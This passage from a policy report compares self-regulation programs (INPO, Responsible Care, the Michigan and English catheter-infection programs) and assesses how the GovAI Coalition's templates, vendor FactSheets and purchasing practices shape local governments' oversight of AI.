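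When a plant ignored INPO's advice, INPO could also turn to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Such disclosures were rare, with only two in about twenty years, but every utility knew that INPO could make another.

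The usual evidence for INPO's success is that the plants run much more reliably than they used to. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors operated about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and above 90 percent of capacity in the three years before the article. A plant that rarely has to shut down is probably well run, but these figures measure electricity production, which an owner can keep up for a while by postponing repairs.

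It is also very hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC changed its own rules after the same accident, and operators gained thirty years of experience. All the utilities belonged to INPO, so there were no American plants outside it to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, mention this as a general problem in concentrated industries, where nearly every company adopts a program at the same time. The NRC and INPO also work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO's own representative gave the utilities' staff most of the credit.

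INPO's private grades add to the difficulty, because researchers without access to them cannot check whether plants changed their practices after a poor inspection. INPO has a good reason to keep the grades private, since plant staff may be franker with inspectors when their admissions won't be made public.

INPO's inspections have not made every owner careful. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed 15 special inspections that the NRC launched in one year after equipment failures, security shortcomings and other troubling events (*The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011*, 2012). Many of the events occurred because owners had tolerated known safety problems. In a later letter, *NRC’s Engineering Inspections* (2017), the group called independent regulation the public's best and most reliable protection. Rees, by contrast, judged INPO highly successful at reducing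 the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox, but he also thought it had unusual advantages, including few companies, little economic competition among them and the NRC's backing.

### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

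The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The pollution code called for continuing reductions but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently disregarded the program, but it had never done so.

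King and Lenox tested Responsible Care against mandatory reports of toxic releases from individual plants, which the Environmental Protection Agency has collected since 1987. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were large and owned about a third of the plants.

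Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those that trigger emergency action at smaller spill sizes. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated a plant's expected emissions from its number of employees. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, divided by the typical size of such differences. For example, a plant that emitted 140 units when 100 were expected would score 1 if the typical difference in its branch was 40. A plant that emitted less than expected would have a negative score.

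Members of the program polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branch, and they were also more common in the dirtier branches. After 1990, members improved more slowly than otherwise similar non-members. Their scores fell by 0.045 less per year, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results therefore provide no evidence that the program reduced emissions, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

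The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, a drop the association could have truthfully cited as impressive progress since it launched the program. But after 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by less than 2 percentage points among members, compared with about 11 points among non-members. One possibility King and Lenox suggest is that the program still helped by drawing outside attention to the companies that had not joined and pushing them to improve.

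Their main explanation is opportunism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the challenges that such programs face. Adverse selection accounts for who joins, because a voluntary scheme attracts companies with poor records. They gain more from a respectable label than clean companies do, and if nobody checks, they can have the label without paying to clean up. Moral hazard means that members make less effort once they have joined, because membership protects them from criticism, which would account for their slow progress.

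The evidence for adverse selection is less direct than it looks. Responsible Care automatically enrolled the members of a trade association founded in 1872, so many of the original participants had probably joined the association for reasons unrelated to pollution. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the program after 1990. They also acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier than non-members because they reported their emissions more fully.

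Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with the selection problem more thoroughly, using 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used a company's other plants to find a factor that made the company more likely to join but didn't directly affect emissions at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up in New Jersey, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for the whole company but doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If membership itself reduced pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

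On average, membership brought no improvement. In several versions of the analysis, it raised air pollution per employee, weighted for toxicity, by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was reducing this figure by 6 percent a year, so joining would have undone roughly a year of progress. The method assumes that engineers at a company such as Dow don't apply what they learn in New Jersey to its operations in Louisiana, and employee numbers are an imperfect substitute for output. Still, two teams using different methods found no benefit.

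The industry changed the program soon afterwards. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, before outside certification began, so their results do not apply to the certified program. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs use outside pressure to discipline members and often have third parties check compliance. He also cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Certification adds an outside check that the program lacked, but an auditor who certifies a management system may confirm that a company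 has procedures without checking whether its emissions fell.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often give drugs through a central venous catheter, a narrow tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in the United States.

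Their program asked staff to follow five precautions that federal guidelines already recommended: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters at the groin, and remove catheters patients no longer needed. Each unit put the supplies on a single cart and used a checklist. Staff stopped any doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The organizers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At first, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 43 kept it on their catheter carts.

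Hospitals count these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, equivalent to ten patients with catheters for a hundred days each. The average rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 before the program to 1.4 between 16 and 18 months after it began. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. It was lower than the average because a few units had very high rates. After adjusting for differences among hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by 66 percent.

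Almost half of the units in the study supplied no figures from before the program, mostly because they were eager and started at once, but the results looked similar in the 53 units with complete records. The researchers had no infection rates from hospitals outside the program. They also couldn't afford to send observers, so nobody knows how often doctors followed the five steps. AI governance usually has the opposite problem, because a researcher can often find the checklist but not the outcome.

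*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that the program worked because it turned the units into a community. The paper calls it a bad mistake to credit the checklist, as newspapers and other popular accounts tended to do, and compares hospitals that copied only the checklist to islanders building a mock runway in the hope that planes would land. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until the program covered 85 percent of the state's intensive care beds. Early on, hundreds of staff joined weekly conference calls. Up to five hundred people attended workshops twice a year, and these gradually added a cocktail hour and project T-shirts. Participants took over much of the agenda and talked openly about problems such as colleagues who refused to follow the steps. Nurses heard repeatedly from many other units that the precautions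 were normal and possible. In Centola and Macy's model, demanding practices need this kind of repeated contact from several sources to spread.

Staff had also thought some infections were unavoidable in intensive care. The organizers told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed them that infection rates varied widely between units. Each unit then received its infection count every month and its rate every quarter, and could compare its rate with anonymous figures for the others.

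The program was voluntary and had no legal authority, but it also had some ways to compel compliance. When a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that didn't work, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also told nurses to call them if a doctor insisted on going ahead without the precautions. No nurse ever called for this reason, but several reported that threatening to call worked very well.

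Five people wrote this account, two of whom had led the program. They wrote it afterwards, from the original plan and the leaders' recollections. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody had tested it by watching the units at work. An attempt to repeat the program in England came closer to testing it.

### The English repeat

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran Matching Michigan from 2009 to 2011 and recruited more than 200 intensive care units. In adult units, infections fell 60 percent, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 at the end, which was almost exactly Michigan's final rate. If the evaluators had compared only the rates before and after, as the original study did, they would have had good reason to call the programme a success.

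However, the agency had admitted the units in four successive groups, so the evaluators could see what was happening in units that were still waiting. Each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after training. If the program had caused the drop, a group that joined many months after the first should have started near the old rate of 3.7. Infections that patients had acquired before they came to intensive care fell just as fast, though the program didn't cover the wards those patients came from. The decline also didn't speed up after a group's training day. Infections were therefore falling throughout English hospitals for some reason other than the program.

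Staggered entry does not solve this problem unless someone analyzes the waiting units separately. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* explains that more groups are in the program late in such a study than early in it, so an existing trend can easily be mistaken for an effect of the program.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the program. Staff in one unit said the program had transformed their practice. In five others they said it had reinforced work already under way, and in the remaining 11 they gave it little credit for anything except a new system for collecting data. Many staff felt that the program was solving a problem they had already dealt with, and on one unit somebody changed the title on the program's file to "Exceeding Michigan". They felt this way because the government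 had made the program's precautions official policy in 2007 and promoted them heavily, and doctors and nurses in nearly all of the units already followed most of them.

The English organizers copied the visible parts of the Michigan program, but their version lacked much of what Dixon-Woods and her colleagues thought had been essential. Each group of units met only for two short training events. The conference calls stopped because few people joined them. Some staff suspected that a government agency would use their figures to punish them. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that someone was supposed to complete the checklist while the doctor inserted the catheter, and only two units consistently used it that way. Staff rarely met colleagues from other units, so most assumed their own unit's practices were typical.

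The one transformed unit had believed its infection rate was fine until it collected the figures, which were far worse than expected. A young consultant (a senior doctor) then had a senior nurse watch every catheter insertion, including the consultants' own, and encouraged the nurse to interrupt. Other units with high rates decided the data must be wrong. This was an easy conclusion to reach because microbiologists had argued at length at the first training session about which infections counted as catheter infections.

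The English results probably don't mean that the Michigan program failed as well. Dixon-Woods and colleagues point to later research with comparison groups, including a randomized trial in which hospitals using the program improved more than the general trend. Researchers also compared deaths among older patients in 95 Michigan hospitals and 364 others in the Midwest. Between 13 and 22 months after the program began, the odds of dying in hospital had fallen by 24 percent in Michigan and by 16 percent elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant, but hospitals without the program had still improved about two thirds as much as Michigan's. Deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more in Michigan.

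Comparisons with outsiders can also understate a network's effect, because the network may influence organizations that have not joined. English units on the waiting list could read the program's materials on a public website, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. Responsible Care might also have helped non-members. An AI network with more applicants than places could handle both problems by drawing lots for the order of entry, collecting the same data from those still waiting, and asking them which of its documents they were already using.

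Matching Michigan did help establish regular counting of infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* traces England's standardized surveillance system to the variation in detection and reporting that the program had exposed. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* suggests that units have fewer infections when they belong to a surveillance network, though it labels this as expert opinion.

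### Inspection, consequences and shared exposure

The networks differed in what they measured, who checked members' work, what happened to members who fell short, and how much one member's failure harmed the others.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Michigan | Matching Michigan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured outcomes | Grades and plant performance, with grades kept private | No target for emissions | Infection rates, from monthly data | Monthly infection rates, which some units distrusted |
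| Inspection by peers | Visiting teams of operators | None; companies assessed themselves | Nurses watched doctors | Nurses watched doctors in a few units |
| Consequences | Embarrassment before other executives, insurance, the regulator | Expulsion possible but never used | Calls to chief executives, requests to withdraw | Few |
| Exposure to another member's failure | High | High for reputation | Low | Low |

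Shared exposure is a poor guide to which of these networks worked. Chemical companies suffered badly from one another's accidents, yet Responsible Care showed no benefit, while the Michigan intensive care network worked even though an infection in one hospital did not harm the others. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care failed because chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can defend through publicity without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities also shared a financial liability, which publicity could not reduce. Shared exposure may matter mostly because it persuades members to accept inspectors and penalties they would otherwise refuse.

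Measurement was not enough either, because the English units had monthly rates and many did nothing with them. The presence of inspection and consequences best matches the programs' results. But this pattern comes from only four programs, and the evidence of cause and effect is weakest for INPO, which had the most of both.

AI deployers mostly lack agreed outcome measures. They have no common unit for failures comparable to infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and cities that use different products for different purposes would struggle to define one. A narrower group might manage it, such as twenty cities with chatbots that answer questions about housing benefits. Each city could check a random sample of conversations every month and report the share with a wrong answer, but someone would have to do the checking. Pronovost and colleagues noted that they could measure infections only because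 Congress had paid for a national reporting system and hospitals already employed infection-control staff.

Peer inspection would be easier to arrange. One city's analyst could spend two days examining how another city tests and monitors a system, much as INPO's operators visit each other's plants. Cities seldom compete, so they have less to fear than banks and other companies from showing a colleague their mistakes. Vendors' confidentiality terms could restrict what cities show each other.

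Consequences for members are scarcer, because a practitioner network can at most expel them, and a city loses little when it loses access to a shared folder of templates. Banks and hospitals have regulators who could take on the NRC's role if they chose to take an interest in AI, but few cities have a regulator that inspects their use of it. Any network whose members had promised in writing to send data could still use the Michigan leaders' methods, since its leaders would need no legal power to phone a mayor or city manager.

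Organizations that deploy AI are only slightly exposed to one another's failures. Cities that buy the same product share its defects, so they benefit when one of them finds a fault, but a wrongful denial of benefits in one city doesn't directly harm another. Insurance is a partial exception. Many smaller American local governments buy liability coverage through joint pools, in which large claims against one member can raise every member's contributions. If a pool asked how members test their AI systems before setting those contributions, each city would have a reason to care how carefully the others work.

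## The GovAI Coalition of US local governments

In 2023, San José's AI and digital privacy staff asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the vendors hesitated to answer. Staff in other governments said they had the same problem. San José proposed working together, and about 50 agencies came to a first meeting in the first week of November, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, a short history on the city's website.

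The coalition grew quickly. It had 140 agencies and 280 users in late January 2024, according to *Government AI Coalition*, a set of slides for a members' meeting (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024). A presentation by the GovAI Coalition (2025) gave more than 850 agencies and 2,500 members for August 2025, and Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, reported more than 900 agencies and 3,000 members in April 2026. That is about three people per agency on average, so the coalition probably reaches only a handful of staff in most member governments.

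Volunteers have done much of the coalition's work, and a team of five in San José organized it for the first four months. In April 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation will fund the transition, Macasero reported in The Mercury News. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a member of the coalition's board, told San José Spotlight that dedicated staff could devote more time to members than volunteers can. According to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent*, supporters expect those staff to work on guidance about transparency, bias and accountability. Dedicated staff would also make the coalition less dependent on a few energetic officials.

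San José intends to keep leading the coalition through the change. The coalition has promised further news at its annual summit on December 9 and 10, 2026, which will be followed by a town hall for government staff on December 11. The program in Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* includes discussions of the coalition's future.

### Templates for policy, contracts and incidents

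The coalition published its first templates in March 2024, four months after it first met. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes how they fit together. A city council adopts the AI policy, which commits the city to using the other documents. The policy sets up a review for AI purchases, requires vendors to complete a form called the AI FactSheet and comply with a vendor agreement, and provides for an incident response plan. It also covers prohibited uses and the retirement of old systems. A longer manual guides reviewers through risk analysis, impact assessment, public engagement, preparation for launch and monitoring.

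The vendor agreement is an addendum that a city attaches to its contract, covering performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. A vendor that signs it also promises to keep its FactSheet up to date. This is the strongest template in the set because a city can enforce a contract. However, it has no effect unless the vendor signs, and Johnson and colleagues heard of several vendors that refused to change their terms.

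The incident response plan draws on federal guidance on computer security incidents. In Gehami and colleagues' outline, staff activate the plan after a harm or a near harm, whether the city built the system or bought it, then contain the problem, handle outside communications, restore the service and record what they learned. The coalition counts routinely inaccurate output as an incident. If a benefits chatbot kept giving residents the wrong income limit, for instance, a city with a working plan would already have decided who should respond and how.

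The coalition at first relied on six questions at the end of the FactSheet for impact assessment, which the vendor answers. A vendor's answers are a weak basis for judging impact, since the vendor may know little about the city's residents or how staff will use the output. By August 2025 the coalition had added a separate impact assessment form.

### A FactSheet, field by field

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* contains 23 items, including six on impact. Several cover the product's name, purpose, intended domain, type of model, inputs and outputs. Others cover regulations in particular places, how well people can understand the system's results, access for people with disabilities and the vendor's policy on responsible AI. The items below are the most relevant to testing. The answers come from the coalition's sample, in which a fictitious company describes software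 that classifies ten-second sound clips.

| Field | Sample answer | What a city still could not tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A Google dataset, with new data added daily, all legally obtained | Whether the legal claim is true |
| Test data | A tenth of the same dataset, plus tests in "X,Y,Z conditions" | How the system performs on the city's own recordings |
| Performance metrics | Three scores and a link for monitoring them | Whether the scores are good enough for the city's purpose |
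| Bias | Mostly voice and music in the training data, with the effect not evaluated | How much this matters locally |
| Robustness | Results from a deliberate attack on the model | How the system handles ordinary odd recordings |
| Update procedure | Yearly, and customers who decline an update lose the system | Whether the scores still hold after an update |
| Poor conditions | Noisy audio, or more than two kinds of sound | How far accuracy falls |
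| Independent study | Yes, with results on request | Who did the study and what it found |
| Flagging problems | A portal with reports on "transit performance" | How to report a problem |

The last answer doesn't address the question, and it seems to have come from another product, since sound classification has no obvious connection with transit. A reviewer who checked only that every box was filled in would still accept the form.

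The performance scores in the sample are hard to interpret because the same model could look excellent by its "area under the curve" of 0.968 or poor by its "mean average precision" of 0.357. An area under the curve of 0.968 means that, if the software has to find sirens, a random clip with a siren ranks above a random clip without one about 97 percent of the time. If only 5 of 1,000 clips contain a siren, the average siren clip would still rank below about 32 of the 995 clips without one. Mean average precision falls sharply when clips without sirens rank near the top of the list, which is why it can be so much lower. The third score, d-prime, is calculated from the area under the curve and adds no new information.

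A vendor could honestly report only the 0.968, and the privacy manager who told Johnson and colleagues that she couldn't tell a good figure from a bad one would have no way to know what was missing. She would do better to test the system on a few hundred of her city's own recordings and count the false alarms, but the form doesn't commit the vendor to allowing that. The form also has no question about red-teaming, although the sample's answer on robustness comes close to addressing it.

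The FactSheet does prompt buyers to ask questions they might otherwise forget. Its field on poor conditions lists hallucinations (plausible but false output) as an example of an error to disclose. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff bought a chatbot without ever discussing hallucinations with the vendor, a subject they would have seen on even a blank FactSheet.

### How vendors filled in the form

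In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government. Two reviewers scored the answers from one to three for how much they disclosed, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare their products. One reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". Another answered the question about performance by saying its product cut the time it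 takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

These scores measure disclosure, and the reviewers did not test any products. A vendor with a nearly empty form may have tested its system thoroughly and kept the results private.

Vendors gave several reasons for holding back information. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and anything a company sends to a government may become public under records laws, so competitors can read it. One vendor described its methods as "our edge". Many companies also build on models from larger developers and cannot describe training data they have never seen. But the coalition's searchable registry is a good place to advertise, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. The coalition had also come to require a FactSheet from vendors who wanted to join. Vendors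 therefore had good reasons to file a form, but little reason to include unflattering test results.

The coalition does not correct for this, because its reviewers mostly check that a form is complete and leave individual governments to judge the content. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not base any quality certification solely on FactSheets, and that cities treat the form as the start of a conversation. For instance, if a vendor writes that it controls bias through mandatory human review, a city can ask what those reviewers do. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and partnered with its leaders, so they had little reason to criticize it harshly.

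The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states make vendor fact sheets a condition for awarding and renewing contracts. A mandate would stop vendors from refusing outright, which was San José's initial problem, but it would not make their answers informative, since most of the 39 vendors filed the form and still left out the results. A state would probably also have to name the tests. New York City's Local Law 144 does something similar for hiring software by requiring bias audits to use specified measures such as the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups.

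### From working groups to committees

The coalition began with five working groups, which wrote the first templates. By August 2025 it had six committees. The working groups and committees match up roughly as follows.

| Working groups, early 2024 | Closest committee, August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | Readiness and adoption |
| Vendor agreement | Procurement |
| Vendor registry | Industry relations |
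| Use cases | Use cases |
| Incident response | None |
| None | Data governance |
| None | Community engagement |

This could be a shift from caution toward adopting AI, but "adoption" may also refer to the coalition's own resources, which it said in 2024 it would support agencies in adopting. The readiness and adoption committee may therefore spend much of its time helping cities put policies in place. The coalition recommends the committee to newcomers as a good place for open discussion with peers.

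The change was also planned early on. In January 2024, before the first templates were out, Gehami and colleagues listed cooperative purchasing and an implementation committee that would hold "office hours" as future plans. Once the templates were written, keeping five drafting groups going for years would have wasted members' time. The coalition has since revised the templates, including the incident response plan, and added a guide to measuring AI performance.

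The coalition was also enthusiastic about AI from the start. In the January 2024 slides, it promised tools to go "from 0 to 90 in using AI in Government". Two months later it was using the same phrase for AI *governance*. Its stated mission was to promote "responsible and purposeful AI" in 2024, and to help public bodies "harness the potential of AI" in the 2025 presentation. The older wording is still on its website, and the five commitments beneath the mission, including vendor accountability, have stayed nearly the same.

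The completion of the first task therefore explains most of the reorganization, but it explains the disappearance of incident response less well. Unlike a policy, an incident plan needs continuing work after it is written. Cities have to rehearse it and share the lessons of their own incidents with the others. The original outline included sharing information after incidents to prevent repeats. Another committee may have taken this over, but the coalition has a committee for vendor relations and none with incidents in its name.

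The coalition's advice to newcomers has a similar gap. The *AI Governance Starter Guide* lists seven steps: reviewing the framework, identifying staff for each role, agreeing on a policy, sharing the templates, exploring uses of AI, training staff and reporting back to the coalition. The guide links to the incident plan and to the advice on measuring performance, but it doesn't include testing a system as a step. The Conference of Mayors' five steps didn't include testing either.

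### Vendors as members and sponsors

Only government agencies took part in the coalition's first phase. Companies have been able to join since March 2024, but they cannot vote or sit on the board, and under the original rules they could attend only some working group meetings. More than 50 companies now participate. Kuehnert and colleagues regularly attended weekly meetings on industry relations, where vendors and public purchasers met.

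The use cases committee advertises "exciting demos" that agencies and vendors present together. A joint demonstration is probably more informative than a sales pitch, since an official who uses the product can describe what it took to install and what staff thought of it. However, an agency that agrees to present with its vendor is probably satisfied with the product, and its staff may not want to describe failures in front of the vendor. If several members then bought the product, it would be hard to tell whether vendor marketing or advice from colleagues had persuaded them.

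Vendors also sponsor the annual summit. GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* lists Amazon Web Services as a sponsor, and GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists Granicus, which sells software to governments. In a brochure for its 2026 events, e.Republic promotes the summit with a sponsor's praise for the turnout and the "quality of engagement". Sponsorship keeps the event cheap for officials, who pay $200 to attend, but it also means that some of the people funding the summit are there to find customers. This doesn't prove that vendors influence the program.

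The December 2026 town hall costs $50 and is open only to government staff, and members can sign up to give short talks or present posters. Officials should find it easier to discuss a disappointing product there than at an event full of vendors. The registry was originally supposed to offer something similar all year. Gehami and colleagues described an agency-only view where members could read about one another's experiences with a vendor's AI. Two years later, Kuehnert and colleagues were still suggesting that the coalition explore ways for governments to share their experiences as purchasers.

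### Copied policies

In March 2024, the coalition set itself numerical goals for the following year. Readers can use these goals to compare how widely different kinds of documents spread.

| Goal | Latest count |
| --- | --- |
| 100 FactSheets by September 2024, and 200 by March 2025 | More than 50 in August 2025 |
| 30 descriptions of AI projects by September 2024, and 45 by March 2025 | More than 50 in August 2025 |
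| 100 agencies with policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025 | No number given in August 2025 |

The coalition reached its goal for project descriptions, though perhaps late, but got only about a quarter of the FactSheets it wanted. Agencies write the project descriptions and vendors write the FactSheets, so the gap suggests that the coalition could get work out of its own members much more easily than out of companies. It doesn't show that members preferred promoting AI to examining its risks. The template for project descriptions has sections on risks, bias and difficulties, so they aren't purely promotional. But the coalition's guide tells agencies that they can copy from one another to "build stakeholder buy-in", which is more useful to an official who wants a project approved than to one who doubts it.

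The missing number for policies matters more, because the coalition's main purpose was to have members adopt the templates. Members have written policies from them, and the coalition asks agencies to upload finished policies to a shared repository. Researchers could use that repository to count how many cities kept the template's requirements for review, incident planning and vendor disclosure, and how many kept only the principles.

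Similar wording in two cities' policies would not necessarily show that they used the coalition's templates. The coalition deliberately matched its templates to federal documents, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, so the cities may both have copied the federal text without looking at the coalition's version. The policies that the Benton Institute summary covers also drew on federal and state guidance. Stronger evidence would be a phrase that first appeared in the coalition's template, or a mistake that several cities had copied.

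City AI policies state principles more often than they prohibit specific uses. *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) compared 24 documents, mostly from large cities, and found that nearly all set out principles such as fairness and transparency, though cities meant different things by them. In Spokane, transparency requires that a system and its data be understandable and documented, while San José also promises to tell the public which systems it uses and why. Only seven of the 24 documents prohibited any specific uses, although the coalition's policy template has a place for such prohibitions.

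The most detailed prohibitions in Liu's examples come from two cities that helped lead the coalition. San José bans emotion analysis and social scoring, among other uses. Long Beach, whose staff member co-chaired the group that wrote the vendor agreement, bans particular products by name, including DeepSeek and the transcription service Otter.ai. This resembles the customizing that Westphal and colleagues found among early adopters in hospitals. It could also be a selection effect, since cities that already had strong views about AI may have been more likely to volunteer to write the templates.

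Washington State, which has its own AI community of practice, is an example of coordination within one government. More than 35 agencies joined workshops and other planning for *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap*, published by WaTech, the state's technology agency, and identified shared opportunities, challenges and needs. Staff from technology, privacy, purchasing and service delivery took part, which should help because privacy officers can raise questions with the people who will use a system. Attendance at these workshops is evidence only of membership, not of changed practice.

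### Purchases outside the templates

Johnson and colleagues found that, besides using free tools and cheap subscriptions, local governments acquire AI systems in several other ways that bypass the purchasing process and therefore the templates.

Companies and foundations sometimes donate software to cities. One city put donations through central review because they still came with a contract and a description of the work, but other cities had no such rule. Vendors also add AI to products that a city bought years earlier. In six of the 19 interviews, staff described struggling to switch off new AI features in software their cities depended on. No one had requested a FactSheet for those features because the cities had never decided to buy them.

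The templates are most likely to affect a purchase made through a formal solicitation, but even then their effect depends on how staff choose the winning bid. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past purchase in which about ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the vendor team's qualifications. A vendor with an empty FactSheet can still win if none of the criteria cover test results.

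Three of the seven cities had responded by creating an AI review separate from purchasing. Employees who wanted a tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and technology staff assessed the risks, whatever the tool cost. For high-risk systems, some cities then required rules for use, public reporting or regular monitoring. The review works best where one central system handles all purchases. An analyst in such a city was fairly confident that its process would catch any AI system, but most of the cities were less centralized.

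The coalition itself promotes one of the routes that can bypass review. Its AI Contract Hub, run with the company Pavilion, helps agencies find and join contracts that other governments have signed. Members had submitted more than 100 such contracts by August 2025.

Cities that join a contract often don't renegotiate it, so the hub could either weaken safeguards or greatly strengthen them, depending on what the original contracts contain. A small town with no lawyer to spare could get the protections of the coalition's vendor agreement by joining a large city's contract that includes it, but it would get the vendor's standard terms if the large city had accepted those. The coalition could check by counting how many of the hub's contracts include the agreement. It could also admit only contracts that do, although vendors might then keep theirs out.

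### Tests, incidents and refusals

There is less evidence about what cities do in practice. Four of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed worked in cities that had evaluated AI systems themselves. One of them, a chief information officer, liked doing this because it kept vendors from reporting only flattering results and gave his staff experience. Seven others thought the vendor should do the monitoring and auditing. The interviews ended in June 2024, three months after the templates came out, so they can't show whether the coalition has changed anyone's mind since.

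The coalition's August 2025 figures don't include how many cities have adopted an incident plan or how many have used one. Low reported use would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean that little had gone wrong, that nobody had noticed the problems, or that officials kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad press.

A few decisions did change, including the refusal over "proprietary" performance data and the cancellation of Zoom, but none can be clearly traced to the coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed a privacy specialist in a large city who described the closest case. A vendor trusted her city enough to fill in the coalition's FactSheet as well as it could, though its answers were imperfect. The city and the vendor then used the form to keep talking and to improve the system, but the account doesn't include what changed or whether residents were better off.

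In its starter guide, the coalition advises agencies to confirm that no department is already engaged in a use before they add it to the list of prohibited uses. An agency that follows this advice avoids a conflict with its police department, but its ban won't stop any existing use. The ban may prevent later purchases, but that effect is harder to observe.

In March 2026, San José's largest public-sector union proposed contract terms that would bar the city from using AI to replace workers, StateScoop reported. If the city agreed, the terms would be binding, whereas the coalition can only make recommendations to its members.

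The coalition could learn more about its influence by asking members to record each AI purchase they reviewed, any test or question that raised a concern, where that test or question came from, and what they decided. An agency-only registry would suit these records, but officials might still hesitate to write that a named product had failed, because public records laws could let the vendor see their comments.

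## Civil service networks in the US federal government and the UK

The GovAI Coalition can recommend a test to its members but cannot require one. In the US federal government, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology and other services for the government, runs a community of practice where staff from different agencies exchange advice on AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets requirements those agencies must meet before they use AI. The community has operated under both Trump administrations and the Biden administration, so its history gives some idea of how closely a network follows government policy.

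### Growth through training

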